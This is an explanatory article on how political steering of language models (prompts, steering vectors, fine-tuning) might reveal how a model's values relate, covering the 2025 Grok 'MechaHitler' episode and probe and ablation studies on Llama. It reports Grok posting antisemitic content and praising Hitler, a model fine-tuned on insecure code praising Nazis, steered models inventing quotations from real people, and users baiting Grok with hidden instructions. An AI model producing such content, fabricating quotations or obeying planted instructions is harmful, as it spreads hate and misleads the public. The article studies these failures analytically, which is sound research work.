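# Inferring a Model's Value Geometry from the Results of Political Steering

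## What is a model's value geometry, and how could steering reveal it?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then train that model further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. The result is the instruction-tuned model that people use in chatbots. These models' answers to political questions often lean one way. Political steering is any attempt to move that lean toward an ideological target, whether by a written instruction, a direct change to the model's internal numbers, or more training.

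A model's value geometry is the pattern of relations among its values: which lie close together, which oppose each other and which are independent. Steering might reveal this pattern because pushing a model toward one position often moves its answers on other topics too. The best-known public case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions and found that its answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste also shifted right. Such a result might mean that these topics are connected inside the model, perhaps because they are connected in the text it learned from or in the society that wrote the text.

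### Activations, directions and angles

When a model processes text, each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation) produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A given change in meaning often corresponds to a step in roughly the same direction through such a space. For example, in word embeddings, an older technique that assigns one point to each word, the step from "woman" to "man" is about the same as the step from "queen" to "king".

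To find the direction for a property, researchers compare activations for contrasting texts. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used ten pairs of antonyms for each property, such as good and bad or great and terrible. They subtracted the negative word's activation from the positive word's and averaged the ten differences. For these pairs, the average points from "bad" to "good". Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used the same method on left-leaning and right-leaning statements. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation to predict whether a statement leans left or right. These weights also define a direction.

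The usual measure of how two directions $u$ and $v$ relate is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine similarity is 1 if $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

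Suppose that $u$ stands for free-market economics and $v$ for harsh criminal sentencing, that both have length 1, and that they lie 60 degrees apart. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Now add one unit of $u$ to an activation $h$. The position of $h$ along $v$ was $h \cdot v$, and it becomes

$$(h + u) \cdot v = h \cdot v + u \cdot v = h \cdot v + 0.5$$

The push moved the activation half a unit along $v$, even though it wasn't aimed at $v$. If the two directions were 90 degrees apart, the same push would not have moved the activation along $v$ at all, and at 120 degrees it would have moved it by -0.5. Inferring geometry from a steering result means running this arithmetic backwards. If sentencing moves half as much as economics, one concludes that the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Whether a model's answers follow this arithmetic has to be tested.

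In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A network therefore has room for far more nearly independent directions than it has dimensions. Kozlowski and Boutyline argue that the large cosines they found between properties encode how the properties relate, and don't result from a lack of room.

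All of this presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false because, for example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, since finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict the claim that some features are.

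Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. They cite an experiment that is a good example of why, on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, but accuracy reached 99% when the researchers defined the feature as "my piece" or "your piece" instead. The information was there in both cases, but whether it looked linear depended on how the researchers defined the feature.

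They also stress that a probe can recover a property that is present in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it to produce an answer. To show that the model uses the property, one has to intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine is meaningful only once the coordinates are fixed. If the two directions of the example lie in a plane, with $u$ along the first axis, doubling the second coordinate widens the angle between them from 60 degrees to about 74. At some points inside a network, such as the queries and keys of its attention mechanism, a change to the weights can compensate for this kind of distortion, so the model computes exactly the same function with different angles. That change does not affect angles in the residual stream, the main channel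 between layers, where most steering research takes its measurements. Yao and colleagues add that a probe, which is a rule for reading a number off an activation, is a different kind of object from a steering vector, which is a displacement of the activation. Treating them as interchangeable takes an extra assumption, although a computer stores both as a list of 4,096 numbers.

### Three ways to steer a model

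The simplest way to steer a model is with a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) used the single sentence "Respond as an American conservative Republican" and a liberal counterpart. A prompt like this makes the model adopt a persona, a character or point of view with its own traits and opinions. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the persona depends on the prompt staying in place.

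A steering vector changes a model's activations directly while the model runs. The method belongs to a research programme that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named and laid out in *Representation Engineering*. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had started with single neurons and the circuits they form. Zou and colleagues proposed a top-down approach that starts with whole representations of concepts such as honesty or power-seeking. They divided the work into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes it, and they warned that a direction good for reading may be useless for control. They therefore asked for evidence that the direction correlates with the concept, that pushing along it changes behaviour, that removing it impairs the behaviour, and that restoring the direction brings the behaviour back. By early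 2025 there was enough work in the programme for Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) to survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They report that most of the early papers assumed that concepts are linear directions.

In Kozlowski and Boutyline's version the push is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat{f}$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the chosen direction at length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push as a share of the activation's own length. They used 0.33, which changed the answers without making them incoherent. Strength matters a good deal in practice. When Hu and colleagues pushed the open model Mistral-7B to the right on a question about inherited wealth, a moderate push gave an answer that favoured inheritance but still mentioned concerns, and a stronger one gave an answer that was hard to read.

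Fine-tuning, the remaining method, is further training on a small dataset. It changes the weights, so its effect persists across conversations and needs no prompt. It comes in two main forms, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compared for their effect on political answers. In supervised fine-tuning the dataset consists of prompts $x$ with model answers $y$, and training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ that the model gives to those answers, by minimising

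$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge chose ($y_w$) and one that the judge rejected ($y_l$). In the older procedure, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises

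$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than the frozen copy does.

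Preference training depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so a pair that takes the same side on immigration teaches the model little about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues found this effect in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Supervised fine-tuning set the models' positions, often early in training, and standard preference datasets then changed them little because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built a dataset whose pairs did differ in values, preference training also changed the models' positions.

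Whatever the steering method, the result to examine is the endpoint, which is the full set of attitudes the model expresses afterwards, on the target topic and on other topics. One answer is weak evidence of an attitude. Bhatia and colleagues call the position in a single answer a stance, and estimate a model's value on a topic by averaging its stances over 50 questions with five answers each. Spillover is the measured change in an attitude that the steering did not target. Two attitudes are entangled if moving one tends to move the other.

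### Three meanings of "value geometry"

Researchers have measured the relations among a model's values in at least three ways, and the phrase "value geometry" fits all of them.

Value geometry, in the most literal sense, means the angles between activation directions. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Steering Geometry*. They built steering vectors for 20 human values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged values on a circle with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Neighbouring values on the circle are 18 degrees apart. The researchers then tested how well the cosines between the model's vectors matched those the circle predicts.

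Value geometry can also mean which answers shift together when someone fine-tunes the model on one of them. Graham and colleagues' economics experiment studies geometry in this sense, comparing answers before and after fine-tuning without measuring any angles.

Value geometry can also mean correlation across prompts or personas. Researchers give one model many roles, put the same questionnaire to each, and look at which answers rise and fall together, as a pollster would with human respondents. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored two small models on 17 values under 101 roles, combining each role with 25 adjustments to the model's internal features. From the resulting 2,525 sets of scores, they inferred a graph of which values influence which.

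These measurements can disagree. Suppose two directions were at exactly 90 degrees, so that the angle between them implied no relation. If every conservative persona in a set pushed the model along both directions and every liberal persona pushed it back along both, the two attitudes would still correlate almost perfectly across the personas, because of which characters were chosen. Something like this may happen in simulated opinion polls. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated across a model's personas as across human samples, and that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Correlations can also depend on how the model is prompted, as *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024)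 found when it tested whether models reproduce the correlations between values that psychologists find in people.

A vector can also steer a value effectively even when its angles to other vectors carry almost no information about that value's neighbours. Abootorabi and colleagues compared vectors that they had computed from differences between activations with vectors that an optimiser had tuned to produce the desired output. Both kinds steered about equally well, but the difference-based vectors matched Schwartz's circle moderately, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51, while the optimised ones hardly matched it at all.

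The angles between a model's value directions are not fixed. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found a similarity of 0.85 between the directions for economic equality and civil authority at layer 8, but -0.17 at layer 28. Kozlowski and colleagues used one-sentence personas to show that the angles also change with the system prompt. The steering method affects how many values shift together. In Gemma-2B-IT, one of the models Kang and colleagues studied, a role prompt shifted 14.6 of the 17 values on average, while adjusting a single internal feature shifted 4.3.

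### The inference from steering to society

The reading of a steered model as a map of connected values is an argument in five steps:

1. Someone pushed the model toward target A.
2. The model also moved on B.
3. So A and B are entangled in the model.
4. So A and B are connected in the text the model learned from.
5. So A and B are connected among people, or in reality.

In Graham and colleagues' experiment, A is right-leaning economics and B is, for example, criminal justice. Steps 1 and 2 describe what the researchers did and measured. Step 3 is an inference from the model's answers to its internal organisation, and the claim depends on the meaning of value geometry: a small angle between two directions, a shared response to training, or a correlation across personas. Step 4 is about the training text, which in this case would have to link market economics with conservative views on crime.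 Step 5 is about the world beyond the model and its training text. Its modest form is that people who favour free markets also tend to favour tougher sentencing, which a survey could check. Its ambitious form is that the merits of the two positions are connected, so that someone who accepts the first has a reason to accept the second.

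## What happened when xAI pushed Grok to the right?

xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk presented it as an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning. On X, the social network that Musk also owns, users can tag @grok in a post and get a short public reply. There is also a private chatbot, and developers can send questions to the model through a programming interface (API). Each of these can have its own system prompt, so the same underlying model can behave differently in each.

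### The sequence of events

Grok's instructions had caused trouble before the summer of 2025. In February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. Czopek (2025), who covered these incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI blamed the May incident on an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

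In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that answer, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Their replies included claims that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths and that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real.

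On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same weekend xAI added instructions to the public prompt to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. Users soon noticed a partisan tilt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

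The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". In its replies, Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. xAI disabled the bot that afternoon and began deleting the posts. It released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July as planned, and apologised late on 11 July.

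xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line after the posts, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a close variant in the revised prompts, which now asked for "empirical evidence" behind such claims. According to The New York Times, an earlier prompt that also allowed politically incorrect claims returned on 15 July.

### What xAI blamed

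xAI blamed instructions and code. Its statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces in full, traces the posts to an update in the software around the @grok bot and calls the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of old instructions to the prompt. It stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 PM the next day.

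One of the old instructions described Grok as "maximally based". "Based" is internet slang, common on the right, for stating unpopular opinions without apology. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time, and identified three lines as responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to set aside its core values for engagement and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already contained, including hate speech.

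These old instructions differ from the lines xAI had added to the public prompt over the holiday weekend. Both sets mention political correctness, but only the public line required claims to be well substantiated.

If xAI's account is right, the most cited case of political steering gone wrong was caused by prompting rather than by a change to the weights. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming stale code instead of its model or its owner, and it published no data from the ablations, but some outside evidence fits its account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *No, Grok, No*, that by all reports the private chatbot was behaving normally while the public bot was not. He also quotes a reply in which Grok described MechaHitler as "engineered for maximum based output", which closely matches the wording of the old instructions.

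Other evidence fits less well. Mowshowitz's account, which runs roughly in order, puts a thread about Jewish executives and "subversive" themes in Hollywood before the praise of Hitler. If that thread predates the evening of 7 July, the old instructions can't explain it. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that xAI's first statement, on 8 July, also promised to "update the model where training could be improved". Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had instructed the human tutors who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology". No one outside xAI knows whether this political training made it easier for a prompt to push Grok into extreme posts. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what political fine-tuning does, because the prompt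 acted on a model whose training is unknown.

### The New York Times test

A few months later The New York Times published the most systematic test of the effects of xAI's changes. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They recreated older versions of the bot by putting the system prompts xAI had used on different dates before the questions. If the model behind the API stayed the same throughout, any difference in the answers between dates comes from the prompts.

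One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents. Without any of xAI's editorial prompts, Grok's answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

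By 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData, a statistics blog, quotes the Times's own sentence that the answers "had moved to the left", and heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same. The Decoder's summary makes the weaker claim that the social answers "still" leaned left.

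This split fits poorly with the idea that a model has one left-right direction and that xAI pushed Grok along it. If each question has its own direction, pointing towards the right-wing answer, then a push moves each answer in proportion to the cosine between the push and that question's direction. If every question lined up at least loosely with one left-right direction, every cosine would be positive and every answer would move right, though by different amounts. For about 14 of the 41 answers to move left, their directions would have to lie more than 90 degrees from the push.

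Two separate directions, one economic and one social, would fix this. Suppose they are perpendicular and the push is $u = 0.9e - 0.44s$, where $e$ points to the economic right and $s$ to the social right. Economic answers then move right by 0.9 of the push and social answers move left by 0.44. That is roughly a libertarian shift, which is somewhat plausible given the 11 July prompt, in which xAI asked Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly. Distrust of authority is compatible with both a smaller state and legal abortion. But this is a guess, and one of the Times's examples is evidence against it. On 8 July Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July that there are only two, so at least one social answer moved firmly right.

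The published summaries count how many answers moved but don't say how far, so some of the third that moved left may just be small fluctuations. Different instructions in a system prompt can also affect different questions, in which case there is no single $u$ to recover. Still, the result contrasts with the fine-tuning experiment by Graham and colleagues, where training on right-leaning economics also moved the model to the right on criminal justice and cultural taste.

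### Nearby traits

The popular explanation at the time was that training a model toward one political trait also brings out related traits. Ryan Cooper, writing in The American Prospect a week after the posts, took this explanation from the AI researcher Andreas Schou. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, kind and truthful, and to avoid bigotry. On Schou's account, what Musk calls "woke" is largely a by-product of this training, so training a model against it also activates the model's associations with cruelty, dishonesty, racism and even Nazism. Schou also drew a conclusion about the nature of anti-wokeness, which depends on whether a model's associations are evidence about society.

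The software engineer Sean Goedecke described the same idea as a "personality space" in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard to give LLMs the right personality*. A base model has learned from the writing of many characters. Later training narrows these to a few, and the system prompt narrows them to one. Developers can't choose which traits lie close together in this space, so pushing a model towards "somewhat right-wing" may also push it towards neighbouring traits. Both writers relied on a then-recent experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also praised Nazis.

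Goedecke guessed that xAI had caused the posts mainly through training on human ratings, because the posts seemed too extreme for a prompt to produce. He also guessed that the prompt contained the name "Mecha-Hitler". The instructions that xAI later published don't contain it, and xAI denies that the model was the cause. The idea of a personality space could still be right, since a prompt can also move a model into a bad region of that space. But explanations that involve no neighbouring traits might also account for the posts.

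The simplest of these explanations is that Grok posted offensive things because it was roughly following its prompt, which told it to be "maximally based" and unafraid to offend. Mowshowitz doubted that a prompt could be enough. So did Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher whom Engadget interviewed for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, and who thought a change in training was more likely. But both were judging the milder line that was public at the time, before xAI published the old instructions.

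Another explanation is that Grok copied what it read. The bot sees the thread it is replying to, and two of the three lines that xAI blamed encouraged it to fit in. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who noticed that xAI had also removed earlier warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Grok 4 soon gave a clearer example of copying, which required no political push. According to xAI's explanation, recorded by Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and picked up the viral meme about MechaHitler. xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and the later Grok 4 prompt printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) includes an instruction to reject inappropriate earlier posts by Grok.

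Musk attributed the posts to baiting, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users did try to bait it. They had unlimited attempts and shared the worst results. Mowshowitz warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received. The reply with "maximum based output" seems to come from an exchange in which a user made Grok choose between "MechaHitler" and another offensive name. Messing thought that baiting explained only some of the posts, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

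Weak safeguards probably contributed too, but they better explain how the posts reached the public than why the model wrote them. Messing would have expected a separate system to detect and block hate speech. xAI announced only after the posts that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

The public record rules out a change in training as the whole explanation, because the trouble was confined to one product and the same model would have misbehaved in the private chatbot as well. By xAI's account, the trouble began after a software update and ended when the old instructions were removed. The record is much less useful for distinguishing copying from neighbouring traits. Testing that would require running the model on both harmless and hostile threads, with and without the old instructions. Praise of Hitler on harmless threads would support the neighbour account,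 while praise only on hostile threads would point to copying. xAI reran the threads that had triggered the posts when it tested its fix, but it has published no such comparison. Copying has somewhat better support for now, given the culprit lines and the surname case. If copying was the cause, we can't learn from the episode how Grok's values relate to one another.

Goedecke cites Google as an example of the same failure in the other direction. In February 2024 Google's image generator added diversity to its pictures so aggressively that it routinely produced black Nazis, which nobody at Google had wanted. He reads this as a push into a strange part of personality space, but it looks more like a rule applied where it didn't fit. Google had aimed for diversity in pictures of people and got it in an unsuitable context, with no other attitude appearing alongside it. Grok is a better candidate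 for spillover because xAI wanted a less "woke" chatbot and unexpectedly got antisemitism, which is a different attitude.

### Where Grok stood in 2026

xAI still sells Grok on its politics. In 2026 a spokesperson described Grok 4.20 to Fox News as "the only non-woke AI in existence". Measurements from the same year don't agree on where Grok stands:

- *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok was the only one to the right of centre, but its mean of -7.8 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied more than twice as much as Claude's.
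- The Washington Post's test in June, by Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, included Grok 4.3. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but exclusively left-leaning answers were still more common, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.
- *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments models mention, put first and develop at length. Grok 4 came out economically left and socially libertarian, like the seven other models, though it was the least likely to open with a left-wing economic argument.

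In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 107 Swedish policy proposals and scored each model's support from -2 to +2. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok 4.3 scored +1.22 and the other five averaged about zero. Grok was also to their right on criminal sentencing and gender recognition. Overall, it was as close to the centre-left Social Democrats as to the centre-right Moderates. The issues that set Grok apart in 2026 were therefore largely social, and the Times had seen it move left on such issues in July 2025. The two tests differ in model, prompts and language, and the Swedish study measured Grok's position rather than a shift, but the 2025 pattern was evidently not a fixed property of Grok.

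Search results also affect Grok's answers. In October the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races, and Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of the answers. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

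The most useful comparison for the neighbour account is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), in which scripted users revealed their politics over several turns and then asked for Grok's view. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok 3 adapted to both sides, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Its answers averaged 0.8 with strongly conservative users and were between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal ones. Grok was also the only one of six systems whose answers on gun control followed the views the user had expressed on abortion. Timoneda stresses that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

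Yet the same Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism in every conversation, including those with users who had expressed sympathy for it, and scored 10 out of 10. So Grok can move further towards conservatives on abortion and guns without changing its position on Nazism. Timoneda didn't test it with the old instructions or in a hostile thread on X, the conditions under which the public bot failed.

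## How is a political direction found inside a model?

At the time of the July 2025 posts, outsiders could study Grok only through its answers. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can look for a political direction in the activations. They collect labeled political text, record the model's activations at each layer, and compute a direction that separates the labels. Then they choose a layer, change the activations along the direction while the model writes, and check what it writes. Tam (2026) took all of these steps with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *The Amplifying Mirror*.

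### From tweets to a direction

Tam started with 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, each labelled with its author's party. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. No method could get every tweet right, because many have no partisan content, such as the ones in which Senator Rand Paul wishes his followers a happy Festivus every December.

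Tam then ran every tweet through the model and saved the activation of the last token at each layer. From these activations Tam computed a difference of means,

$$d = \mu_R - \mu_D$$

where $\mu_R$ is the average activation over Republican tweets and $\mu_D$ the average over Democratic ones. Tam also trained linear probes, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ chosen so that

$$P(\text{Republican} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

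is high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the direction $\hat{w}$, and the projection $\hat{w} \cdot h$ gives each tweet a partisan score.

Tam measured success by AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then rose slowly to about 0.945. Tam chose to intervene at layer 18. A change at the last layer would have no later layers to affect, and at layer 14 the representation has only just stabilized.

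At layer 18 the probe direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets left out of its training. The parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a simple cut-off between those averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly, far more than the 64.4% the model classified correctly when asked. Either the model contains information about party that its answers don't reflect, or the probe learned from its many labels to detect something the model never uses.

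### Why "the" partisan direction is ambiguous

The difference-of-means direction at the same layer had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap to mean that partisanship occupies more than one dimension, but uneven noise could also produce it.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the average Republican tweet were 1 unit higher than the average Democratic tweet on both. The first coordinate also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to party, such as topic, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The second varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The difference of means gives both coordinates equal weight, so the noise in the first drowns much of the signal and the AUC is 0.71 (for independent, bell-shaped noise). The best possible direction is

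$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary within each party. This direction nearly ignores the noisy coordinate and has an AUC of 0.945. It is 43 degrees away from the difference of means, even though both come from the same data, and a single direction is all one needs to separate the parties as well as possible.

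Some results from Hu and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise matters. They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, so both sides covered the same topics. In Llama 3 8B, the difference of means then classified 92% of new statements correctly, compared with 96% for the probe. In the smaller Llama 3 3B, the figures were 74% and 95%, so matching the topics doesn't always close the gap between the two methods.

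Tam's better evidence for several dimensions comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here at most 64 out of 32,768). Of the ten features most important for predicting party, five were recognisably partisan. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. The probe direction therefore looks more like a weighted sum of talking points than a single idea of party.

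The difference of means describes how the parties' tweets differ on average, while the probe describes how best to tell them apart. This is a problem for value geometry because any angle between "the partisan direction" and, say, a direction for gun control depends on which method the researcher used.

### Pushing along the direction and removing it

To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Tam used two interventions. Addition pushes the activation along the direction, as in Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiments, and ablation removes the activation's component along it:

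$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

Ablation sets the partisan score to exactly zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat{w}$ unchanged. Tam applied both ablation and pushes of 15 to 30% of the activation's length to 150 prompts on contested issues.

Steering reversed some of the model's answers. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote of "a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. The second answer also attributed a quotation with a specific estimate of the tax increase to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, but Tam could find no source for the quotation. Invented quotations from real people were common, and Tam considers them more harmful than the changes of opinion.

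The push also changed the model's answers to some questions that weren't openly political. Asked where in the US to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

Tam calls the changes "systematic and predictable" but doesn't count how many of the 150 answers reversed, or compare the steering with an equally large push in a random direction. Two of the paper's five political examples don't fit that description well. When steered right, the model generated a warning that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions, and an argument that a law enlarging the Supreme Court to 13 justices would be constitutional. Made-up details also aren't specific to partisan steering, since the ablated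 model produced a fake newspaper byline.

After ablation, the model's completions often still had a political lean. The prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" now led to a plain biographical sentence, but in other completions Medicare for All was now "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis". Tam offers three explanations: the lean may be spread through the model's weights, partisanship may have dimensions that the probe missed, or later layers may rebuild the signal from other information.

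A probe can easily miss part of the difference between the parties. In the two-coordinate example, removing the probe direction leaves about two thirds of the average difference, nearly all in the noisy coordinate. Another possible explanation is that a score of zero isn't neutral. The neutral point is midway between the two parties' averages, and if that isn't at zero, ablation itself pushes the model towards one side. Training new probes after the ablation, at layer 18 and at later layers, would help separate these explanations. For example, if party were unreadable at layer 18 but readable again at layer 25, the later layers would be rebuilding it.

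### Lawmakers, news outlets and attention heads

Tam built on the method that Kim, Evans and Schein describe in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 probes. They used DW-NOMINATE scores rather than party labels. Political scientists calculate these scores from roll-call votes, and lawmakers who vote alike get similar scores, from -1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

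For each of 552 politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, Kim and colleagues asked the model to generate a statement by that person, and recorded each head's activation $x$ just before the statement began. The probes then minimised

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \theta \cdot x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \|\theta\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is the politician's score and the last term keeps the weights small. For politicians left out of the training, the best heads in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna gave predictions with rank correlations of about 0.85 with the true scores. Probes that could also learn curved relationships did no better overall, and when the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

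The same probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, although Kim and colleagues hadn't trained them on any outlets. This suggests that the probes detect something more general than a list of voting records. But the prompts in both tests contain little more than a name, so the probes may be detecting reputations that the model has memorised.

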